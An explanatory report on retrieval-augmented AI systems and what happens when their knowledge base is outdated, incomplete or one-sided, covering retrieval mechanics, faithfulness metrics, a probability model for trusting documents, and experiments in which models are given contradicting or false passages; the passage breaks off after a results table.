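# AI systems that answer from an organization's own documents, and what happens when the documents are wrong

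## How an AI system answers from an organization's documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building AI systems that answer questions from a chosen set of documents. Software first finds passages that seem relevant to the question. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, then writes an answer from those passages. Shops, banks, hospitals and government offices use such systems to answer customers and staff from help pages, manuals, contracts and internal policies. The knowledge base is the collection of documents the system can search. The operator is the organization that deploys the system, writes its instructions and chooses its documents.

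Operators generally treat the knowledge base as true, and the design depends on that assumption. The system can still produce a fluent answer with a citation if a page is out of date, if nobody wrote a page that covers the question, or if someone picked the documents to favor one side.

### Origins and appeal

Without documents, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at the date of the training data and normally leaves out an organization's private files. Retraining a model whenever a policy changes would be slow and expensive, whereas editing a file in a knowledge base takes minutes. Readers can also check an answer against the page it cites, which they cannot do with a fact stored in a model's weights.

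*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. Lewis and colleagues connected BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (small by present standards), to a searchable copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages. To show that the system's knowledge could change without retraining, they built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked who held 82 positions, such as president of a country, that had changed hands between those dates. With the index of the matching year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. The results show that replacing the index can update the system's answers, as Lewis and colleagues emphasized, and they are also an early measurement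 of how much accuracy falls when the index is out of date.

### From document to answer

The software first cuts every document into passages, often called chunks. OpenAI's *File search* documentation, for a commercial tool of this kind, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words. A token is a word or a piece of one. Each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the chunk before it, so that a sentence cut off at one boundary appears whole in the next chunk. OpenAI's current *Vector Stores* reference lists the same figures.

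Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticRAG* that cutting documents into chunks discards headings and document boundaries. In a long policy manual, a notice on the first page that the policy has lapsed can easily end up in a different chunk from the rule it cancels.

The system then needs an index, which can be built in two main ways. The older way is to list every word along with the passages that contain it. A standard formula called BM25 then scores each passage higher the more often the question's words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. This kind of search takes little computation and matches words exactly, but if someone asks about "getting my money back", it may miss a page that only uses the word "refund".

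The other way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model produces these lists, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's tool uses 256 numbers per chunk by default. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a list of the same length and looks for the chunks whose lists are closest. The 2020 design measures closeness with an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adding up the results. The retriever (the part that chooses which passages the model sees) gives each passage a probability proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), where q(x) is the embedding of question x and d(z) is the embedding of passage z.

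Neither embeddings nor keyword search is best in every case. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embeddings with BM25, a keyword-ranking method, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on a set of ordinary search questions but rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, on a fact-checking task. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with plain pattern matching on 116 questions about long chat histories. Pattern matching did better in every pairing of model and software when the results went straight to the model. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, embeddings did better in five of the ten pairings.

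Many products therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a method called reciprocal rank fusion. A passage at rank r in a list earns 1/(k + r) points, where k is a constant, and the software adds up the passage's points from both lists, with weights that the operator can adjust. Another model, the reranker, may then rescore the best candidates to set the final order. These scores all measure how well a passage matches the question. Unless the operator adds a rule about dates, a cancelled refund policy can rank as high as its replacement when someone asks about refunds.

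The system puts the top passages into the context, the text the model receives when it answers, along with the operator's instructions and the question. Space there is limited. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Customizing chunk size for file_search tool*, a user quotes a default maximum of 20 chunks, which comes to at most 16,000 tokens. The model receives nothing else from the knowledge base. Its instructions usually require it to answer only from the passages, cite them, and abstain (reply that it cannot answer) if they are not enough.

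The model still draws on what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) when it answers from retrieved documents. In the 2020 experiments, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the search questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

### Agents that do their own searching

In the pipeline described so far, the search ends before the model starts to reason. In a newer design, the search is run by an agent, a model that can call software tools repeatedly and decide after each result what to do next. Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that gives the agent four tools. One searches the whole collection, one finds a phrase inside a document, one opens a document at a chosen line, and one condenses the notes so far when the context fills up. The agent can take up to 15 steps, and on one test it averaged between four and five tool calls per question.

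On 150 questions about long company filings, this system answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for conventional RAG and 94% for a model that was given the right pages directly. It used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. On a harder test of finding the right document, it ranked that document first 49.6% of the time. The paper reports this as a 5.9-fold gain over a single search, but that search tool scored only 8.4%. The best embedding model is a fairer comparison, at 27.8%.

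The agent in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) has only a command line and a tool for reading files, and it keeps searching until it is confident enough to answer. Microsoft's *Agentic retrieval overview* describes a commercial version, in which a model splits a complicated question into smaller ones and the software runs searches for all of them at once.

An agent has a better chance of catching a stale page, because it can open the full document, check the date and search again. But it may not do so if an old page answers the question plainly and the agent is confident in that answer. In the system of Suresh and colleagues, an agent that runs out of steps must answer from whatever it has found.

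### Faithful and wrong

In the rest of this report, an answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. It is correct if it is true or states the rule now in force, whatever the passages contain.

Faithfulness is the easier one to measure, since nobody needs to know the right answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out a procedure that is now common. A language model splits the answer into a set of short statements, S. The model then checks each statement against the retrieved passages and keeps those it can infer from them, V. The score is

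F = |V| / |S|,

the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements. The current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, has the same formula, and so does the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

Suppose a shop has extended its refund period from 30 to 60 days and published a new page without removing the old one. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The retriever picks the old page, and the system answers that she has 30 days and that the money will go back to the card she used. The old page supports both claims, so the answer scores 2/2, or 100%, even though the deadline is wrong.

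| Passages in the context | Answer | Claims supported | Faithfulness | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 30 days, back to the card | 2 of 2 | 100% | No |
| Old page | 60 days, back to the card | 1 of 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Both pages | 30 days, back to the card | 2 of 2 | 100% | No |
| New page | 60 days, back to the card | 2 of 2 | 100% | Yes |

In the second row, a model that had learned the new period in training would lose half its score for giving it. In the third row, the model is given the right page, but the wrong answer can still score full marks because one of the two passages supports it.

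Measurements also show a gap between faithfulness and accuracy. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sets of passages that disagree with one another. They scored the answers for accuracy and used Ragas to score faithfulness. When the passages came from different times, GPT-5 answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, with a faithfulness of 88.5%. When some passages were plausible misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness, 89.9%, but the second-lowest accuracy, 38.6%. Choosing a model for the misinformation task by its faithfulness score would therefore have meant choosing one of the two least accurate. The accuracy and faithfulness percentages cannot be subtracted from each other, because accuracy is measured per question and faithfulness per claim. Newer models have since replaced both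 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score is imperfect even as a measure of grounding. Es and colleagues found that it agreed with human judges in 95% of comparisons, but each comparison was between an answer written from the passage and one written without it, which is a fairly easy contrast. Some tools instead penalize only claims that contradict the passages. Under that rule, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.978 for a model given no documents, higher than with any real retrieval method, because there was nothing to contradict.

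Ragas errs in the other direction when documents are incomplete. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), it marked down all twenty hand-checked answers, including five that the author considered clean, because it counts even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. An operator who optimizes for this score may discourage honest admissions of ignorance. The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies between papers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses it for accuracy on questions that the model had enough information to answer. A vendor's faithfulness score of 98% therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

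### Three faults of a knowledge base

The refund page was correct when it was written, but a later rule has replaced it. Even perfect grounding in an outdated document does not prevent a wrong answer. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing AI systems, notes that in banking, too, a grounded answer can rest on an outdated source.

A coverage gap is a topic on which the knowledge base has no documents, or none from one of the sides. For example, the shop may never have written down whether goods bought in a sale can be refunded. The retriever will still return something, most likely the general refund page, unless the operator has set a minimum score. The model then has to decline to answer, extend the general rule to sale goods, or answer based on what shops usually do.

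The third fault, a one-sided knowledge base, is harder to see. Each document may be true, but someone selected them so that together they mislead. For example, the shop's collection might describe its paid warranty in detail but leave out the free repairs that the law already guarantees. A reviewer who checks the pages one by one will find no errors.

A model can give an unbalanced answer even when its documents are balanced. Yang and colleagues found that models relied more on whichever passage came first. On questions with opposing viewpoints, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 92.5% for faithfulness but drew unevenly on the passages it was given.

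### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

An AI system can detect a fault in the documents only when it encounters conflicting information. In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted these conflicts into three kinds that later work has largely kept.

- **Document against memory** (context-memory conflict). The context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The retrieved page gives 30 days, and the model learned 60 in training.
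- **Document against document** (inter-context conflict). Two passages in the context contradict each other, as when the retriever returns both refund pages.
- **Memory against itself** (intra-memory conflict). The model gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data.

Xu and colleagues regard conflicts between the documents and what the model learned in training as unavoidable in RAG, because the documents change and the model's weights do not. Models often follow the document, though how often depends heavily on the test. Following it can correct outdated knowledge, but can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the document is outdated or false.

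Yang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of disagreement between documents: misinformation, faulty inference, change over time, different levels of detail, different perspectives, and different things that share a name. Only some of these have a single right answer. If two passages differ because one names a disease and the other names the broader syndrome, both can be correct. Many agents also carry notes from earlier sessions and written procedures for particular tasks, and the two can conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats such a conflict as a special case of conflict between documents.

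Many of the worst errors involve no conflict between the retrieved documents and the model's memory. If the retriever returns only the old refund page, and the model never learned this shop's policy, nothing in its memory contradicts the page. The same is true when the collection has a coverage gap, or when it is one-sided on a subject the model has learned little about. Private facts are a main reason for building these systems, and the model is least able to detect mistakes about them.

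Several kinds of evidence help show how much all this matters, and each has limits. Theoretical work can show when it is reasonable to trust a source, but its assumptions may not hold in a real office. In controlled experiments, researchers supply old or false documents, or remove documents, and count the wrong answers. This isolates the cause, but the researchers decide how often the fault occurs. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts were rare when her group collected real evidence for fact-checking, and that synthetic tests had exaggerated their impact. Studies of people can measure whether readers notice a bad answer, but usually in an artificial setting. Reports from systems in use establish that a failure happened, but seldom how many others went unnoticed. Rules and audit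 methods set out what operators should check, but finding out whether they do requires separate evidence.

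## Theory: when an AI system should trust the documents it is given

Suppose the shop's refund page gives 30 days for returning a coat, but the model would have answered 60 without it. Which answer deserves more trust depends on c, the chance that the knowledge base is right on a question of this kind, and m, the chance that the model's own answer is right. Assume for now that the two are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Assume also that two wrong answers never match.

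### The odds in a disagreement

The documents and the model are both right with probability cm, and then they agree. Otherwise they disagree, which can happen in three ways:

- only the documents are right, with probability c(1 − m);
- only the model is right, with probability m(1 − c);
- both are wrong, with probability (1 − c)(1 − m).

Dividing the chance that only the documents are right by the total chance of a disagreement gives

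P(documents right | disagreement) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c) + (1 − c)(1 − m)].

The denominator simplifies to 1 − cm. If c is 0.95 and m is 0.6, the result is 0.38/0.43, or 88%. With the same model and the same kind of disagreement, lowering c to 0.5 gives 0.20/0.70, or 29%.

The documents are the better choice when c(1 − m) is larger than m(1 − c). The cm terms cancel, which leaves c > m. This makes sense because always following the documents gives a correct answer with probability c, and always following the model does so with probability m.

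When the model and the documents disagree, even the answer more likely to be right can be wrong more often than not. With c at 0.5 and m at 0.6, the model is right in 43% of disagreements and the documents in 29%. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a system one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. Under that scoring, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above one half, so here it should abstain. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead of one, the threshold rises to 90%, and even the 88% in the first example is too low.

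Dropping the assumption that wrong answers never match changes the two results but not the comparison between c and m. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so they no longer show up as a disagreement, and the results rise to 93% and 40%.

### What an average hides

Operators rarely know c for a single page. They may know an average from checking a sample of answers, but an average of 0.95 can include a group of pages that are much less accurate. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions, 900 covered by current pages that are always right and 100 covered by lapsed pages that are right half the time. The documents give 950 correct answers, so c averages 0.95.

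A model with m = 0.6 will disagree with the documents about 430 times, and the documents will be right in 380 of those cases, which is the 88% from the formula. On the lapsed pages, it will disagree with them 70 times, and the documents will be right in only 20 of those cases.

Always following the documents therefore works well on average but fails on the lapsed pages. Using the model's answers for those pages would raise the number of correct answers only from 950 to 960, because the model makes many mistakes too, while correcting the pages would raise it to 1,000. The model is more useful here for flagging possible errors. Under the assumptions so far, its answer differs from the documents' answer in all 50 cases where the documents are wrong, but someone would have to check 430 disagreements to find them.

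Pham Van and Tran prove a more general result about rules fixed in advance, such as "follow the documents" or "trust the model". The score of any such rule is a weighted average of its score when the documents are right and its score when they are wrong, so it changes linearly with the share of documents that are right. Someone who knows that share can pick the best rule for it and do at least as well as someone who always uses the same rule. A rule that works best for a well-kept collection will generally lose to another rule if the collection is bad enough.

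An AI system could use the size of the disagreement between its own answer and the document to decide which to trust. Pham Van and Tran show that this cannot help if the disagreement is the same size on average whichever side is wrong. They tested the idea on general-knowledge questions accompanied by facts from Wikidata, some of which they had altered to point to a wrong answer. A large disagreement was a sign of an error, but did not show whether the model or the document was wrong. One of the methods they tested, AdaCAD, pushes the answer further toward the document the more the document changes the model's predictions. With altered facts and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the average strength of the push was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not.

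Pham Van and Tran then built a system in which the operator states what share of the documents they expect to be right. They trained it on data where one document in four was right, which is odds of 1:3. If the operator states one in two, or 1:1, the system triples the odds that each answer from a document is right. An answer's chance of being right can then rise from 40% to 67%, and the system gives that answer instead of abstaining.

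When given the true share, this system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the documents were right. The researchers knew the true share because they had set it, but an operator would have to estimate it, preferably for each kind of page separately. The system's confidence was also less reliable on new material. On an outside test with Llama, its confidence averaged 49% on answers that were right 18% of the time.

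### Private facts

For a private fact, such as the most a cashier may refund without a receipt, m is zero or close to it. With m = 0, the formula reduces to c, because the model always disagrees with the documents, whether they are right or wrong, and so its disagreement is not evidence for or against them.

| Pages and kind of fact | c | m | Documents right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
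| Well-kept pages, public fact | 0.95 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Lapsed pages, public fact | 0.5 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Well-kept pages, private fact | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| Lapsed pages, private fact | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question contradicts right and wrong pages equally often, so its disagreement is no evidence that a page is wrong. A model that guesses from what shops usually do might reach m = 0.1, but its disagreement would lower the probability that the page is right only from 95% to 94%.

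The model therefore cannot act as a check on internal policy. A more capable model would have the same problem unless its training data included the policy. Pham Van and Tran's system lost its advantage where the model lacked knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was wrong 60% of the time without documents. Their system scored 2.0 with that model, compared with 11.4 when the model just read the documents and answered. For private facts, a warning has to come from another source, such as a date on the page, a second document or a member of staff.

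### Errors that the sources share

The formula assumes that the model forms its answer independently of the documents, but in most RAG systems the model reads the passages first. Pham Van and Tran looked at questions that their two models could answer correctly without documents. After reading altered facts, the models were right only 8% and 12% of the time, even though the instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge. When the software first had them write notes on what they knew, the figures rose to 67% and 32%.

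The same problem affects attempts to measure m. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks the model for its own answer when it already has the documents, and notes that this is not the same as an answer given without them. A method in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) instead uses two prompts, one for the model's own answer and one for the answer from the document. The model then weighs its confidence in each.

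Separate prompts cannot remove errors that the model picked up in training. If the old refund page was on the shop's public website for years, the training data may contain it, and the model may answer "30 days" without seeing any document. If the model repeats half of the 50 wrong answers in the earlier example, 25 errors cause no disagreement and instead appear to be confirmed. Outdated pages are probably more prone to this than other errors, because the old version has had longer to spread.

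Documents can also share errors. Suppose a page is three times as likely to give a certain answer if that answer is right as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, three independently written pages that give the answer would raise the odds that it is right to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27:1, while three copies of one page would raise them only to 3:1. Staff often paste policies into handbooks, training slides and email templates, so a retriever can easily return several copies of a cancelled rule and only one copy of its replacement.

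### True documents that mislead

A small calculation shows how much a one-sided knowledge base can mislead. Suppose a company has run ten trials of a product, each with a two-in-three chance of a favorable result if the product works and a one-in-three chance if it does not. A favorable result therefore doubles the odds that the product works, and an unfavorable one halves them.

Five trials of the product came out favorably and five did not. A reader who starts at even odds that the product works and reads all ten reports ends at 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, or still 1:1. If the company puts only the five favorable reports in its knowledge base, a reader who takes them at face value ends at 2⁵, or 32:1, which is a 97% chance that the product works. Every statement the reader relied on is true, so a high c does not prevent this error.

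A reader who knows how the company chose the reports can correct for it. If the company keeps every favorable report and drops the rest, the correct odds depend on how many trials it ran:

| Trials run | Reports left out | Odds that the product works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 32:1 |
| 8 | 3 | 4:1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1:1 |
| 12 | 7 | 1:4 |

The odds also depend on how the company selects which reports to include. Suppose it ran ten trials but had room for only five reports, so it would have left out a sixth favorable one. The reader then learns only that at least five of the ten were favorable, and the odds come to about 4.3:1.

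### When readers can correct for selection

The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters. The buyer assumes the worst about a missing fact, since a salesman with good news would have shared it. A salesman with mediocre news therefore does better to share it too. The same reasoning applies to slightly worse news, and so on, until hiding anything gains the salesman nothing.

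The argument works only if the buyer can verify that the seller has reported everything they know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear result. A seller who knows that the product is bad can stay silent, and the buyer cannot tell whether the seller is hiding a bad result or has no clear result. Suppose half of all products are good and the test gives a clear result 80% of the time. If sellers reveal only good results, a silent seller has a good product in one case out of six. Even buyers who understand this will overestimate bad products.

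Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N available facts. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing), the salesman shows the k most favorable facts. A RAG system can also take in only a limited amount of text, but its retriever ranks passages by relevance, not by how favorable they are. The kind of selection Milgrom describes happens before retrieval, when the operator decides what to put in the collection.

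In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested a game of this kind with 414 students. A computer drew lettered balls from either a red or a yellow urn. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn and the balls and chose what to show another, the receiver, who then stated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the stated chance was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

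When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance at 0.82 on average, which matches the correct figure of 45/(45 + 10). Their average after seeing an A fell to 0.64 when the sender could choose which of 50 balls to show. The correct figure would have been almost exactly 0.50 if senders had always shown their best ball, because 50 draws from either urn nearly always include an A. A minority of senders held back balls that would mislead, which made an A slightly more informative. Even allowing for this, receivers guessed about 0.10 too high.

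These receivers knew how many balls the sender could choose from, and they got feedback after each of 30 rounds. Readers of a knowledge base usually have neither advantage. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that, without repeated feedback, many people were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke) found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them.

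Requiring more disclosure may not solve the problem. Farina and colleagues argue that forcing senders to show a fixed number of balls would do little when they have many to choose from, because they already show nearly as many as they can. Showing a larger share of the available evidence does help in theory. By the same logic, requiring a knowledge base to contain at least five trial reports does little if the company has fifty to choose from.

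Competing sources are another possible remedy. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the sources' interests may not need competition between sources. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, but it can help a great deal if the sources have sharply opposed interests.

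A model in a RAG system usually lacks the information that a sophisticated reader would need. Its context does not list the reports that the operator left out, and there is often no competing source, because one operator chose all the documents. The model might use general knowledge to suspect that the reports were selected, for example because five successes in a row look too good. But it cannot tell whether the odds should be 32:1 or 1:4 unless it can find out how many trials there were. The customer has even less information if she sees only the answer.

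### Why gaps follow a pattern

A knowledge base can become one-sided without anyone intending it. Research on organizations gives reason to expect that the missing documents will not be a random sample.

Walsh and Ungson (1991) define organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that people can use in present decisions. They locate it in individual employees, the culture, work procedures, the structure of roles and the physical workplace. A knowledge base contains only the part that someone wrote down. Written rules tend to cover standard cases, while experienced staff remember the exceptions. For example, every cashier in the shop may know that the manager accepts a returned coat on day 35 if the tag is still on, but the AI system will refuse the return if nobody has written this down.

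People also leave things out because they are afraid to raise them. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 article on organizational silence, Morrison and Milliken describe workplaces where employees know about problems but do not tell their superiors. They trace this silence to managers' fear of negative feedback and to unstated beliefs, such as that management knows best or that disagreement is unhealthy. Employees come to see speaking up as dangerous or pointless.

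Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working business students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage in its summary of a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, based on interviews with 40 employees. The two figures may well come from the same interviews, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

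This research concerns what employees tell their managers. Applying it to knowledge bases is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. If staff hesitate to report that a product is failing or that a procedure does not work, fewer documents will record it, so the missing documents will tend to contain bad news, like the five missing trials. Silence also makes c harder to estimate. Morrison and Milliken warn that managers may take silence as a sign of consensus and success. An operator who judges a knowledge base by the number of complaints could make the same mistake, especially about pages that staff have learned not to question.

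### The value of one official answer

There are good reasons to follow the documents even if they are sometimes wrong. If the model follows the page, the shop treats its customers alike, staff can point to the page when someone disputes a decision, and a wrong answer can be fixed in one place. If the model departed from the page whenever its confidence was high, two customers with the same coat might get different deadlines because they worded their questions differently.

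The organization itself decides the right answer to some questions. A shop normally sets its own refund period, and a model has no authority to change it to match what most shops do. The shop's refund page can still be wrong, for example because the shop has since changed the period or the law gives customers more time.

The earlier comparison can also include the value of consistency. If giving everyone the same answer is worth v, as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, then following the documents is better when c + v > m. With c at 0.5 and m at 0.6, any v above 0.1 is enough. A v that high seems plausible for expense forms or dress codes, where people mainly need a common rule. It is much less plausible for the dose of a medicine, since a patient who gets the wrong dose gains nothing from everyone else getting it too.

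Consistency also has a drawback, because one wrong page misleads everyone who asks. The error may persist even though, in theory, so many identical errors should be easy to notice. Morrison and Milliken argue that errors tend to persist when nobody passes on negative feedback, and an organization that values agreement too highly may discourage that feedback.

The case for one official answer is therefore fairly strong for rules the organization sets itself, and weaker for facts about the outside world. It does not justify a selective collection, which would give every customer the same misleading 32:1. The system also does not have to hide its doubts. It can give the official 30 days with the date of the page, mention that another page has 60, and alert the person responsible for the policy.

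## Experiments in which a document contradicts what the model knows

Comparing the accuracy of the documents with that of the model shows which one a system should trust. To test which one a model will follow, researchers create conflicts between them. They ask a model a question without any document and note its answer, then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer. The context-following rate is the share of these conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer. In the remaining cases, it repeats its original answer or gives a third one.

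Published rates range from about 6% to 100%, and GPT-5.5 alone has produced both extremes. Much of the spread comes from how researchers write the passage and the instructions.

### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and used software to replace that answer with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

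Their main model was T5, which they trained to answer questions from a passage. After the swap, it still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on a dataset called Natural Questions, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news articles. Often it gave neither answer. Larger versions of T5 favored the original answer over the new one more strongly than smaller versions.

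Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write a complete false passage instead of swapping a name in an existing one. For example, if a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT would write a fluent passage saying that Jeff Dean held that job. To remove questions on which a model's own answer was shaky, they showed the model its earlier explanation and dropped the question if it changed its answer. Models usually accepted the false passage when it was the only one they were given.

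According to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), the models in the 2021 experiments ignored the document about 47% of the time, while the models Xie and colleagues tested followed it about 96% of the time.

How the passage is written explains at least part of the gap, because Xie and colleagues tried both methods on the same models. One swapped passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The swap had left in the monument, a strong clue to the original answer, so tests of this kind partly measure whether a model reacts to a clumsy edit. The models also differed. T5 had been trained on the same kinds of questions that Longpre and colleagues used to test it, which gave it more opportunity to memorize answers.

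Later work also suggests that fluent writing makes models more likely to accept a false claim. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. But in Pythia, a family of older open models, an unrelated paragraph about plant cells could have a similar effect. Placed between the false statement and the question, it raised one model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In two newer families, the same paragraph sometimes lowered the rate, by as much as 28 percentage points in one and 39 in the other.

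The effect also depends on how many of the retrieved passages contain the altered answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models still gave a memorized answer 2% to 15% of the time when every passage contained the altered answer. When only some did, the models leaned toward the original answer. Xie and colleagues similarly found that models shown one passage supporting their own answer and another contradicting it tended to keep their own. A wrong document therefore has the most influence when it is the only one retrieved.

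### Small errors are harder to reject

These tests show whether a model follows the document or its own knowledge, but a useful system would follow correct documents and reject wrong ones. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both abilities in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

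When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time, the lowest rate among six models. (The paper's text also gives 15.7% for Claude Opus, which does not match its table.) When only the document was right, both models used it in about 90% of cases. So Claude Opus rejected more errors than GPT-4o but accepted corrections about as often.

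Models accepted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. A busy nurse is also less likely to notice the 45 mg error than the 300 mg one. Many errors in company documents are probably moderate too. For example, a refund period of 30 days looks normal even if the correct period is 60.

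Wu and colleagues also found that models followed the document more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. Adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the wrong answer but also lowered their overall accuracy.

FaithEval, another test from 2024, rewards the opposite behavior. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing models, FaithEval has 4,992 questions with three kinds of passage. The model should reply that the answer is unknown if the passage lacks it, report the conflict if the passage contradicts itself, and answer as the passage does if the passage states something false.

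In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), GPT-4o scored 47.5% on the false passages and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 55.2%. The paper suggests that larger models may rely more on what they learned in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not fit that pattern well, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 scored the same.

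GPT-4o appeared to rely on the documents too much in ClashEval and too little in FaithEval. The two tests used different passages and also rewarded different behavior. An operator who reads that a model handles conflicts between documents and its own knowledge well needs to know which behavior the test rewarded.

These scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) gives figures for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which is small and open. It favored the document's answer in 88% of conflicts on NQ-Swap, a test with swapped answers, and in 98% on ConflictQA. The paper compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, so the figures do not show what the model would write if left to answer freely.

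### One false sentence

The paper by Jeripity Venkata also reports new experiments, with 450 questions and five models. The questions come from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. They fall into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, software drew a wrong answer of the right type and put it into a confident sentence. The answers were sometimes absurd, as in a sentence that named John Farrow, who died in 1954, as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

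Each model first answered the questions without help, then answered them with the false sentence placed before the question. In another condition, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and a message then presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. On 100 of the questions, the models received an instruction either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge and bear in mind that the document might contain errors. The study used 9,970 calls to the models.

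| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after giving own answer | Followed it when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
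| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

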